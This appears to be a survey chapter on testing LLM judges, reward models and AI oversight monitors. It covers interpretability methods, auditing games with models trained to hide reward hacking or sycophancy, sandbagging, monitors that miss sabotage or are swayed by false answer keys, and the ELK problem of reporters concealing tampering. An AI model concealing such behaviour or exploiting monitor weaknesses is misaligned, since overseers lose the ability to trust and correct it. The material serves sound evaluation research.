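The choice of which changes to test matters even more for a judge. If a judge's stated reason for preferring answer A is that it corrects an error, a reader would predict that the judge will change its verdict if the correction is removed and keep it if the answers' author labels are swapped. GPT-4o's rationales about clarity and completeness might pass many tests that change those qualities, since the qualities may well have influenced its verdicts too. They would fail once the tester swapped the dates, so a simulatability test for judges should include changes to cues that the rationales never mention.

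## Looking inside the judge

GPT-4o never mentioned the dates that shifted its verdicts. When a judge's weights are available, a developer can record the numbers it computes while reading, find the ones that represent a date, remove them, and see whether the verdict changes. This experiment edits the judge's processing instead of its input, which helps with properties such as tone that are hard to change in the text without changing something else.

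A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a unit called an MLP transforms the numbers for each token separately. The last token's activations determine the next word, which may be the verdict.

A probe is a small classifier that the tester trains on the judge's activations to predict a property the tester can name, such as whether an answer carries a date label. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the date label, but the judge may still ignore it.

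A sparse autoencoder helps to find out what else the activations represent, including properties nobody has named. A single number in an activation usually mixes several concepts. The autoencoder therefore converts the activations **h** into a much longer list **z**, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original as **ĥ**. One common version minimises

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> |*z*<sub>j</sub>|.

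The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each entry is called a feature, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as bold type.

Activation patching shows whether particular activations affect the verdict. The tester runs the judge on two versions of an input, copies activations from one run into the other, and measures

effect = (*X*<sub>patched</sub> − *X*<sub>corrupt</sub>) / (*X*<sub>clean</sub> − *X*<sub>corrupt</sub>).

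Suppose a judge rates a good summary 4 and the same summary with a wrong name 2. If copying one layer's activations from the run on the good summary into the run on the altered one raises the rating from 2 to 3.5, it restores 1.5 of the 2 lost points, so the effect is 0.75.

### Where a rating forms

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) used patching to trace errors through two open judges, Themis and Prometheus, as they rated news summaries. GPT-4o inserted one error into each summary and recorded which words it had changed. The eight kinds of error included wrong names, negations and spelling mistakes. The researchers kept only the pairs of original and altered summaries that the judge rated differently.

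Both judges have 32 layers. The error first showed up in the earliest layers, at the changed word. In Themis, attention heads around layers 13 to 15 carried the information to the last token, and later layers turned it into a rating. The researchers used the logit lens to see when the rating formed. This method applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations, which shows what the model would answer at that point. The rating emerged sharply at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus, for all eight kinds of error and on a second collection of summaries. Llama 3 8B, the general model behind Themis, formed its rating at layer 28 and changed it for only about 39% of the pairs.

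Themis settled on a rating of 2 after a wrong name or a negation, but 4 after a wrong tense. Most people would probably rank these errors the same way, which is mildly reassuring. Vasava and Jiang conclude that the judges follow a structured procedure instead of reacting to surface features. Their results don't rule out a reaction to surface features, because a judge that penalized any odd-looking word could also react at the changed word and form its rating late. The study also leaves out the errors that the judges missed, where a shortcut might be easiest to see. Changing the name in the article and leaving the summary alone would better test whether a judge compares the two.

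### One judgment, two answer formats

Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) looks for the source of such conflicts in five open models and five tasks.

They wanted to know which connections between a model's parts affect its rating. Patching every connection would take too long, so they estimated each effect from a single backward pass:

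effect ≈ (**s**<sub>clean</sub> − **s**<sub>corrupt</sub>) · **g**.

Here **s** is the output of the sending part on each version of the input, and **g** is the gradient of the expected rating at the receiving part. The estimates were then checked by actual patching. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in rating.

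The researchers traced the connections once for ratings from 1 to 5 and once for labels such as "Yes" and "No". Some parts of the model, mostly in the middle and later layers, mattered for both formats, while others, mostly near the end, mattered for only one. On a grammar task, for example, 3 of the 17 attention heads they examined in Gemma 3 12B served both formats, 9 served only ratings and 5 served only labels. According to the researchers, the verdicts conflict because the shared parts form a single judgment, which the format-specific parts then translate unreliably.

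To test this, Feldhus and colleagues copied the shared parts' activations from a run that was rating a good item into a run that was about to give a bad item a negative label. In Qwen2.5 7B, the label became positive at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks. Results from the other models support the theory less well. Across all 24 combinations with results, the label flipped more than half the time in 7 and less than 10% of the time in 11. They think the format-specific parts did not respond to the copied activations in those cases, but acknowledge that the shared parts may work differently in each format.

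They also switched off the shared parts, and the models' ability to judge collapsed. In four of the five models, general knowledge mostly declined less than when they switched off the same number of random parts. This comparison is a weak test of whether general knowledge was preserved, since Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on clinical questions still fell from 78% to 48%.

If the explanation is right, two answer formats can produce different verdicts even when the judge's reasons are the same. A developer who tests a cue with counterfactual pairs should therefore keep the answer format fixed.

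### Removing formatting from a reward model

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how formatting affects six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 mini wrote answers in Markdown, which uses symbols to produce headings, bullet points and bold type, and then made a second copy of each answer with only the symbols removed. After filtering, 500 pairs remained. In one pair, a list of tips for a birthday party lost its heading, bullets and bold type but kept every word.

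Next, they looked for features that respond to the difference. They ran both versions through a reward model, converted the activations with existing sparse autoencoders, and averaged each feature over the text. For pair *i* and feature *j*, the difference is

*d*<sub>ij</sub> = *z̄*<sub>j</sub>(formatted) − *z̄*<sub>j</sub>(plain).

A feature ranked highly if this difference was large on average and varied little between pairs. The search covered about 1.3 million features in the first ten layers, and the researchers kept the ten highest-ranked features. They left out the later layers because the autoencoders, which came from the original Llama model, reproduced the reward models' activations poorly there. The search could therefore miss features that a model learned while being trained as a reward model.

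They then set the ten features to zero whenever the model scored an answer, rebuilt the activations, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

Finally, they measured how the verdicts changed on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy for the six models.

| Which answer has better formatting? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 88.1% | 83.0% |
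| Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| The wrong one | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The ten features affected the verdicts. Suppressing them raised accuracy by 7.3 points when formatting favoured the wrong answer and changed it little when both answers had the same formatting. A model that ignored style should score about the same in all three rows, but suppression narrowed the gap between the first and last rows only from 41.9 points to 29.5, a reduction of about 30%. The paper's statement that suppression "eliminates format-based differences" is therefore too strong. The remaining gap may come from formatting features that the search missed or from other aspects of style.

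For comparison, Sun, Yu and colleagues subtracted the average difference between activations for formatted and plain text, without an autoencoder. This made the reward model Skywork favour plain text. Its accuracy was 20.8% when the right answer had better formatting and 81.5% when the wrong one did. They conclude that debiasing requires the autoencoder. However, they subtracted the full difference from every answer, including plain ones with no formatting to remove, and a smaller subtraction might have worked better.

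Features can also have different effects in different models. When the researchers suppressed Skywork's formatting features in another reward model, Tulu 3, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% where formatting favoured the wrong answer. But it fell from 73.8% to 63.4% where formatting was equal, so the suppression probably removed something useful too.

A later method, *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require the developer to choose one bias in advance. It trains features to represent a list of attributes, such as length and confidence. For each new set of answers, it ranks the attributes partly by how closely the scores vary with them, then edits the last step of the reward model to reduce its dependence on the highest-ranked ones. This raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 52.5% to 60.8% across five reward models. A developer could also use the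 ranking to choose which attributes to test as possible biases.

### Warning signs in the activations

Activations may also help to identify individual verdicts that need checking. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added cues to answers without changing their content. One was the prefix "GPT-4:", and another was a note saying that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful. In three open judges, each kind of cue tended to move the activations in a characteristic direction **v**. The researchers then changed the activations directly:

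**h**′ = **h** + α**v**.

Adding the direction made the judge score an answer without the cue as if the cue were there. When the answer did contain the cue, subtracting the direction restored the original score. Random directions of the same size had roughly a tenth of the effect.

A probe using these directions also predicted which answers would lose at least a point because of an unfavourable cue. On three benchmarks it wasn't trained on, it scored 0.82, where chance is 0.5. A method that used only the text scored about 0.63. Xu and colleagues say that moving along these directions is enough to change a score, but they don't claim that the judge normally reaches its scores this way.

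*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tries to detect when a harmless edit has reversed a reward model's preference between two answers. In some pairs, GPT-4o paraphrased the words that most affected the score. In others, the researchers added a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. For a deliberately poisoned model, they added a trigger word to the prompt. They trained classifiers to distinguish edited pairs from originals, using either raw activations or features from a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on conversations about harmful requests.

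| Edit | Reward model | Raw activations | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Added remarks | Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Trigger word | Poisoned model | 54.3% | 92.7% |

The gap is surprisingly large, given that the autoencoder computes its features from the raw activations. Averaging may explain part of it. The researchers averaged both the features and the raw activations over each answer, which can blur a brief signal in the raw activations. The autoencoder picks out such signals at each token before the averaging.

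The classifier may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style, since GPT-4o rewrote the paraphrased pairs but not the originals. Testing it on paraphrases that left the preference unchanged would help settle this. Repairing the verdicts was harder than detecting the edits. For Skywork, a learned correction restored the right preference in 81.3% of pairs with added remarks but only 20.5% of paraphrased pairs.

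### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Other studies have found that sparse autoencoders do no better than simpler methods, or do worse. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two large evaluations from 2025. In one, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using autoencoder features did not beat those using the model's own activations. In the other, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including asking an LLM, were better than autoencoders at detecting a concept in a text, and prompting and further training were better at making a model write about one. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give autoencoder research a lower priority.

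Peng and colleagues reply that these tests all start with a known concept. A tester can train a probe for a known concept or ask an LLM about it, but neither method finds concepts that nobody has thought of. They argue that autoencoders are most useful for finding such concepts, and cite work that used autoencoders to find which concepts predict readers' engagement with news headlines.

By this argument, a developer who suspects that a judge favours long answers should start with edited pairs or a probe, and use an autoencoder when they have no particular bias in mind. SteerRM is some evidence against this, because it uses autoencoders on a known target and reports good results, but its comparison with direct subtraction was weak. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that autoencoders' results on known concepts are improving.

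### Auditing games

The claim about unknown concepts needs a test in which someone knows the answer but the investigators don't. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test, called an auditing game. They gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system, trained it to conceal this, and asked four teams to investigate. Three teams found the objective. But people can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so one game provides little evidence of which tools helped.

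In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable by using an AI investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or writing code that passes tests without solving the problem. Training also discouraged the models from confessing. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which succeeded if any of them was right.

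| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing many texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing many messages as if the model were the user | 53.2% |
| Answering many questions from a forced opening | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools don't need access to the model's activations. They use a second LLM to write varied prompts, and without it they did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that use activations helped with some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by about 4 points on models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

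A model with a hidden bias against AI regulation was an exception. The investigator identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes.

These results weaken the case for autoencoders as a discovery tool, but the investigator was responsible for some of the failures. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder highlighted features about the format of programming problems. The investigator responded with general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have connected those features to the cheating. Access to activations may also matter more for some kinds of deception. In another game from 2025, investigators with only ordinary access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

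### From a feature to a particular verdict

A developer who finds a promising feature first has to work out what it means. Researchers often have an LLM label features from the texts that activate them, but the labels can be wrong. GPT-4o mini labeled one of SteerRM's formatting features as references to data structures and functions in programming. In those texts, the feature responds to the symbols for bold and italic type, which are common in programming guides, so an auditor who read only the labels would have missed its connection to formatting.

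A feature that accompanies a verdict may also have little effect on it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, had Gemma 2 9B complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Suppressing the feature that a standard method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Suppressing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

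More generally, they compared two ways of predicting whether suppressing a feature would raise or lower the model's score for an answer. Where suppression had any effect, predictions from correlations got the direction right in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions from gradients. Some of the failures may be predictions of no change, because the correlations used only the last token. These tasks didn't involve judging, but SteerRM also selects its features by correlation, so it needs the suppression step.

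An average effect doesn't show why the judge reached a particular verdict either. Suppressing SteerRM's ten features changed accuracy by several points, so most verdicts probably didn't depend on them. To find out whether formatting decided a particular verdict, a developer could suppress the features on that item alone, and then suppress equally active but unrelated features as a control. If the verdict flips only when the formatting features are suppressed, formatting probably mattered. If it flips in neither case, formatting may still have contributed, because another reason may have been enough to produce the same verdict.

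It is also unclear how well these findings apply to the strongest judges. Most of the judges and reward models in these studies are open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and they usually give a score straight away. A judge that reasons at length first may reach its verdict while it writes, so a tester would have to examine the activations throughout the reasoning as well as at the final token.

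## Applying the tests to AI systems that oversee other AI

Developers increasingly use one AI system to check the work of another. A monitor might read a coding agent's log to look for sabotage, or a long proof to look for a false step. Like any other judge, a monitor can be right for the wrong reasons, but this is harder to detect in oversight because the inputs are long, serious faults are rare, and few people know enough to check the verdicts, and in some cases nobody can.

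### Long logs and rare faults

A judge that does well on short inputs may do badly on long ones. In *StepShield* (2026), an LLM judge's score for catching rogue agents early fell from 0.71 on logs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on logs of 15 to 20. The judge scored higher when it saw the five steps before the current one (0.59) than when it saw all the earlier steps (0.55). *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two of them did almost perfectly on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop. A developer who has shown that a judge ignores some cue in short answers therefore has to repeat the test on inputs of realistic length.

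Rare faults cause a different problem, because a judge can seem to detect faults that it cannot see. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures this with a simulated customer-support desk. A script handles each refund request correctly, and a program then changes one step, for instance by issuing the refund without checking the customer's eligibility. Four of the six types of fault leave the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge based on Qwen2.5 14B, given only the request and the reply, still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type.

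But it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, since it was reading the same text. Those flags were right verdicts that had nothing to do with the fault. Mohammadi exposes them by subtraction:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

For these four types, Δ was 0. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged every run with these faults and none of 100 clean runs. It still did badly on another type of fault, where the agent invented a promise in its reply. It flagged one of the four invented promises every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs.

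Across all six types, the judge that saw only the reply flagged 61% of faulty runs and 33% of clean ones. If 5% of runs are faulty, 1,000 runs contain 50 faulty and 950 clean ones, and this judge would flag about 31 of the faulty runs and 314 of the clean ones. Only 9% of its flags would be right, so an expert would have to read 11 flagged runs, on average, to find each faulty one. The better judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 3.6%, and at that rate only about 55% of its flags would be right.

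Developers often do not know how many faults a monitor misses, because finding out requires people to read everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) did this for a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's built-in judge had caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people confirmed. The judge's rubric covered the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalisation, so some problems may have fallen outside it. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors detect misbehaviour, but not whether they correctly identify where it occurs, partly because trustworthy labels are scarce.

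### Monitors with an answer key

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) labels whether each solution's final answer is right and which step, if any, is the first to state something false. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a solution in numbered steps to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, two LLMs debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing where each proposed label came from.

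The researchers planted no errors. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error. So 16% of the right answers came with an error in the reasoning.

Eight LLM monitors then looked for the first false step, with and without the reference answer. In the main comparison, the prompt described the reference answer as known to be correct and warned that a right answer can follow from unsound reasoning. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed, rose from 0.637 without the answer to 0.796 with it.

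A program that only compared final answers would have done better than that. It would have flagged the 83 solutions with wrong answers, which are 78% of the faulty ones, and passed all 130 sound solutions, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888. But it would have missed all 24 solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer.

The monitors' improvement followed the same pattern. On solutions with wrong answers, the trusted answer raised the share they flagged by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a right answer but an error, the share fell by 8.3 points (95% interval from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0). The study therefore gives no evidence that the trusted answer helped monitors detect these errors.

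The two groups contain different solutions, which might differ in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues ran a second experiment with seven of the monitors. They kept each solution fixed and changed only the answer presented as correct in the prompt. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they presented the solution's own wrong answer as correct. Monitors then flagged these solutions 65.9 points less often than when given the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had named exactly the right step when it had no answer. Monitors passed the solution in only 2 of these cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the matching false answer.

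The reverse swap paired each of 50 sound solutions with a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 58.0 points. In 82.9% of the 199 new flags, the monitor marked an interior step as wrong instead of the conclusion, although the researchers had labeled every step sound. A person who read only the flag would have seen a specific objection to the physics, with no sign that the supplied answer had prompted it.

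Stronger monitors were just as vulnerable to false reference answers. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the solutions with wrong answers when it had no reference answer, but only 19.2% when it was given a reference answer that matched the solution's wrong answer.

Using a trustworthy answer key is a sensible way to find faulty solutions, but it is a shortcut when the goal is to check the reasoning. A monitor in real use often has no answer key, and the keys that exist can be wrong. The researchers closely reviewed 99 questions and judged the reference answers to 16 of them incorrect or physically defective.

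The result for the 24 solutions is less secure than the swap result. The group is small, and the lead author had to settle 16 of its labels. Only two of the 24 contained an error in the argument that the answer depended on. One question asked how a mute on the bridge changes a resonance frequency of a violin. The model argued instead that an amplitude goes down. Its answer, "down", was still correct because the mute's extra mass also lowers the frequency.

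An answer key may not help a judge if the work is hard to compare with it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer for a set of security analyses. The jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one that blamed an overflow on embedded null characters, even though all the functions involved stop at the same null character. When the researchers required quoted evidence from the code, the jury accepted almost nothing.

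### A correct flag on the wrong step

Suppose the first false claim in a solution is in step 4, but a monitor flags the solution because of step 9, which is sound. The verdict is right because the solution contains an error, but the stated reason is false. If the complaint about step 9 is also the operative reason, correcting step 4 would not remove the flag. An expert who checks step 9 and finds it sound may clear the solution, or a developer may change step 9 unnecessarily.

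In the physics study, monitors often flagged a faulty solution without naming the right step. Without the answer, they flagged 62% of the faulty solutions on average but named the right step in only 26%. With the answer, they flagged 84% and named the right step in 38%. In both conditions, fewer than half of the correct flags were on the right step. Monitors flagged a step after the true first error in 21% of faulty solutions without the answer and 35% with it. Those with the answer may have been working backwards from the conclusion, though the experiment does not establish this.

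People also often disagree on the exact step. In a pilot where six annotators marked 18 solutions, pairs agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% on the exact step and 64.3% to within one step. The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a solution tries an approach and then drops it. Some of the monitors' "wrong" steps are therefore defensible. But on 19 solutions where the physicists, the LLM debate and the final label all picked the same step, monitors without the answer named it only 38% of the time.

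Monitors have similar trouble in other settings. *HelpMeOut* (2026) tests whether they can spot errors in household tasks as the tasks unfold. With reasoning on, four large models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised a first alarm at the right point in 42% to 50% of the episodes with errors. They also raised alarms in 30% to 77% of the correct episodes. The human reference did better, with 73% well-timed first alarms and 17% false alarms.

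A monitor's explanation of its false alarms can also leave out some of their causes. *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* collected 4,551 judgments from five LLMs that checked compliance work. In about 60% of the false alarms, the stated reason was that the evidence could not be matched to the option it supported. Adding labels to the evidence eliminated that complaint, but the same LLMs still rejected some correct work, more often when the record of the steps was more detailed.

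### A judge that predicts what people would say

All these tests require someone who knows which verdicts are right, or at least how a change should affect them. The hardest case is when people can check some verdicts but not others.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and a plan might leave the camera still showing the diamond after it is gone. The developers therefore train a part of the AI, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases simple enough for people to label.

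Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the AI has worked out about the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. The two give identical answers wherever people label correctly. If people sometimes make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes. The difference appears only after tampering that nobody can see, when the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

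A judge could be a human simulator too. A judge trained on programs that engineers labeled correct or faulty might learn to predict whether an engineer would notice a fault. It would agree with the engineers on everything they can check, but pass programs with subtle bugs that they would miss. This fits the definition of a shortcut, since the engineers wanted to know whether the code works, not what they would think of it.

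*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two results about idealised AIs that always choose the highest-scoring answer. First, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable AI will learn to simulate the evaluator. Second, even perfect feedback during training does not guarantee honesty. If the evaluator would make mistakes on some cases outside the training data, training that depends only on behaviour may still produce an AI that simulates the evaluator, though the result does not establish how likely this is.

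The proofs also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. The Alignment Research Center's announcement *ARC's first technical report* describes the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty, so the problem may be harder in practice than in the proofs.

Most of the methods in earlier sections can do little to expose a human-predicting judge:

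- Agreement scores will be high wherever people can check. Grades for written rationales may be even more misleading, because a judge that predicts what people find convincing should write rationales that people find convincing.
- Feature attribution, automated searches and planted labels look for properties of the input. The judge's prediction of a reviewer's opinion is not in the input, so the tester cannot remove it.
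- Contrast sets help if the person who writes the edit knows more than the people who labelled the training data. A judge that flags a planted bug that most engineers overlook is not just predicting most engineers. It might be predicting better engineers, though, and nobody can plant a bug that no human understands.
- Rewriting can reveal shared mistakes. If confident wording impresses people without making an answer better, a judge that predicts them should favour it about as much as they do. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested did not fit this pattern for flattery, which they favoured far more than people did.

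Methods that look inside the model have a better chance, because a translator and a simulator would use different information. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two situations that look the same on camera, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. A simulator gives the same answer in both, while a translator gives different ones. Developers might therefore favour reporters whose answers respond to the AI's internal state. But a reporter could use that state to choose randomly among stories a person would believe. Under other proposals, developers would look for signs that a reporter is modelling people, but an obfuscated simulator could hide those signs. These counterexamples show how a method could fail in the worst case, not that it usually would.

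Experiments have been more encouraging. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In one task, the errors came from treating negation words as a sign of contradiction, the old SNLI shortcut. The researchers trained probes on the activations for Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. They measured

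share of gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the score of a probe that follows Bob's errors and the ceiling is the score of one trained on correct labels. The best kind of probe recovered 75% of the gap, so much of the truth was still there to read even when the model's output was wrong.

But these models had also learned the right answers, and a single word triggered the errors. A judge that has learned only to predict reviewers may not represent the truth separately from their opinions. Like the judge, a probe trained on human labels could learn to track either the truth or human opinion, because the two match on easy cases.

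*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another approach, which trains a model across a range of oversight quality so that developers can later ask for the verdict of an ideal evaluator. On questions too hard for the best real evaluators, nobody can check directly whether the model's answer is the truth or a slightly improved version of human opinion.

Evidence about a model's internals also doesn't show that an outside monitor works. Li and colleagues suppressed a direction in one model's activations that was linked to identifying a vulnerability. This changed 15 of the model's 59 verdicts, while suppressing random directions changed 5 to 11. But the jury that read the same model's analyses still did worse than it would have by calling every analysis correct.

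### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | How its cost grows | How it fails on open-ended judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial inputs | Inputs with separable parts | A shortcut exists in the data | With each combination of hidden parts | The remaining parts may be fair grounds for the verdict |
| Contrast sets | Experts who can write small edits | The verdict follows what should decide it | With every item, and faster for long inputs | Experts may disagree about the effect of an edit |
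| Feature attribution | The judge's weights, or many runs | Which words to suspect | With the length of the input | Length, tone and structure have no location |
| Rewritten pairs | An LLM that rewrites, checks on its edits, repeat runs | The average effect of a named property | With properties, items and repeats | A rewrite changes other properties too |
| Automated search | Many inputs and an LLM that proposes properties | Shortcuts that nobody suspected | Steeply as the effects become smaller | It misses what the LLM does not propose or cannot edit |
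| Graded rationales | Experts' reasons, or a strong LLM grader | The stated reasons are acceptable | With every item that needs reference reasons | It penalises good reasons missing from the reference |
| Planted cues and rationales | Paired inputs and written rationales | The rationale omits something that moved the verdict | With each cue | It covers only the planted cues |
| Tests of activations | The judge's weights | A representation affects the verdict | With the size of the model and length of its reasoning | The meaning of a feature may be unclear |
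| Clean originals and swapped answers | Planted faults, or a reference answer | Flags depend on the fault, or on the answer key | Little, once the faults exist | Planted faults may differ from real ones |

Contrast sets and expert-written reference reasons require expert time for every item. Most of the other methods only require experts to check samples of machine output, so a team with few experts can start with those methods.

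### An order of tests for a team with few experts

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, treat expert time as the cost to minimise. In their setting, an AI writes many proofs, few of them valid, and a filter decides which ones experts read. Let *p* be the share of proofs that are valid, *r* the share of invalid proofs that the filter rejects, and *m* the share of valid proofs that it rejects by mistake. For each valid proof they find, experts read on average

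1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *m*)]

proofs. The researchers first limit *m*, since losing a rare valid proof is costly, and then make *r* as large as possible.

The OSVerify system splits proof checking into two steps. First, some LLM calls look for possible errors, each in the whole proof or in one piece of it. Other calls then check each proposed error several times and decide whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Checking a proposed error is easier than judging a whole proof. On one set of research problems, the same LLM scored 0.90 at checking proposed errors and 0.68 at judging whole proofs, where 0.5 is chance.

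With a 5% limit on *m*, OSVerify rejected 70.4% of invalid proofs on a set of competition problems, compared with 38.4% when the LLM voted on whole proofs. If one proof in ten is valid, experts would read about 3.8 proofs for each valid one instead of 6.8. Training the checker raised the rejection rate to 89.6%, so experts would read about 2 proofs for each valid one. Across the benchmarks, the system left experts 46% fewer invalid proofs to read, or 57% fewer with the trained checker.

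These scores still include some right verdicts with wrong reasons, because rejecting an invalid proof counts as a success even if the named error doesn't exist. The researchers did screen the proposed errors in invalid proofs for accuracy when they trained the checker. Without that screening, the trained checker rejected 84.8% of invalid competition proofs instead of 89.6%.

In oversight, the rare cases that a filter must not lose are the faults. The same formula applies if faulty runs take the place of valid proofs. A team could then work in this order:

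1. Experts write down which reasons are acceptable and which faults are serious, before anyone sees a result.
2. Without using experts, the team reruns the judge to measure noise, hides the parts that should matter, compares planted faults with clean originals, and swaps any reference answer. It should fix a judge that flags clean originals as often as faulty runs before asking an expert to read its flags.
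3. An LLM proposes possible shortcuts and writes edited pairs at realistic length. The team keeps the properties that move verdicts by more than the noise, using sample sizes worked out as in the search for unknown shortcuts.
4. Experts check a sample of the edits behind those findings, to confirm that the correct verdict did not change.
5. Experts then check individual complaints from the judge. For each one, they record whether the named fault is real, whether it is serious, and whether it is in the right place.
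6. The team sets the threshold for flagging on cases that it has not used for anything else. Nie and colleagues used 100 valid proofs for this. They aimed to reject at most 5% of valid proofs, and on new problems the filter rejected 2 of 50.
7. Once the judge is in use, experts keep reading some of the cases that it clears, because complaints can never reveal the faults it misses.

If the team has the judge's weights, it can test the model's activations after step 3, once it has specific properties to look for. If nobody can check the real cases, planted faults that the experts understand are the best available substitute.

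For steps 5 and 7, the team must choose which cases experts read, and the judge's stated confidence is a poor guide. Lail (2026, *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*) had GPT-5.6 Terra predict the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 15 when it gave nearly all the information, although its predictions were far more accurate in the second case.

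Lail recommends separating cases where the judge is uncertain because it has too little data from cases on which experts truly disagree, since more labels help only with the first kind. On a set of sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, choosing cases by the uncertainty due to limited data removed 83% more error per expert label than choosing them by total uncertainty. Choosing the cases with the fewest existing labels did about as well, so a small team can start with that.

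Adding more LLM judges does not fully replace experts. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that when judges make the same mistakes, a large panel can be worth only a few independent votes.

LLM ratings can reduce the number of expert ratings needed to estimate an average. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a method in which an LLM rates every case and experts rate a random sample, which is then used to correct the LLM's ratings. Suppose a study using only expert ratings would need 200 of them, and the LLM's ratings explain 70% of the variation in the experts' ratings. Then 65 expert ratings and 2,000 LLM ratings give the same precision. However many LLM ratings are added, the study will still need at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 expert ratings.

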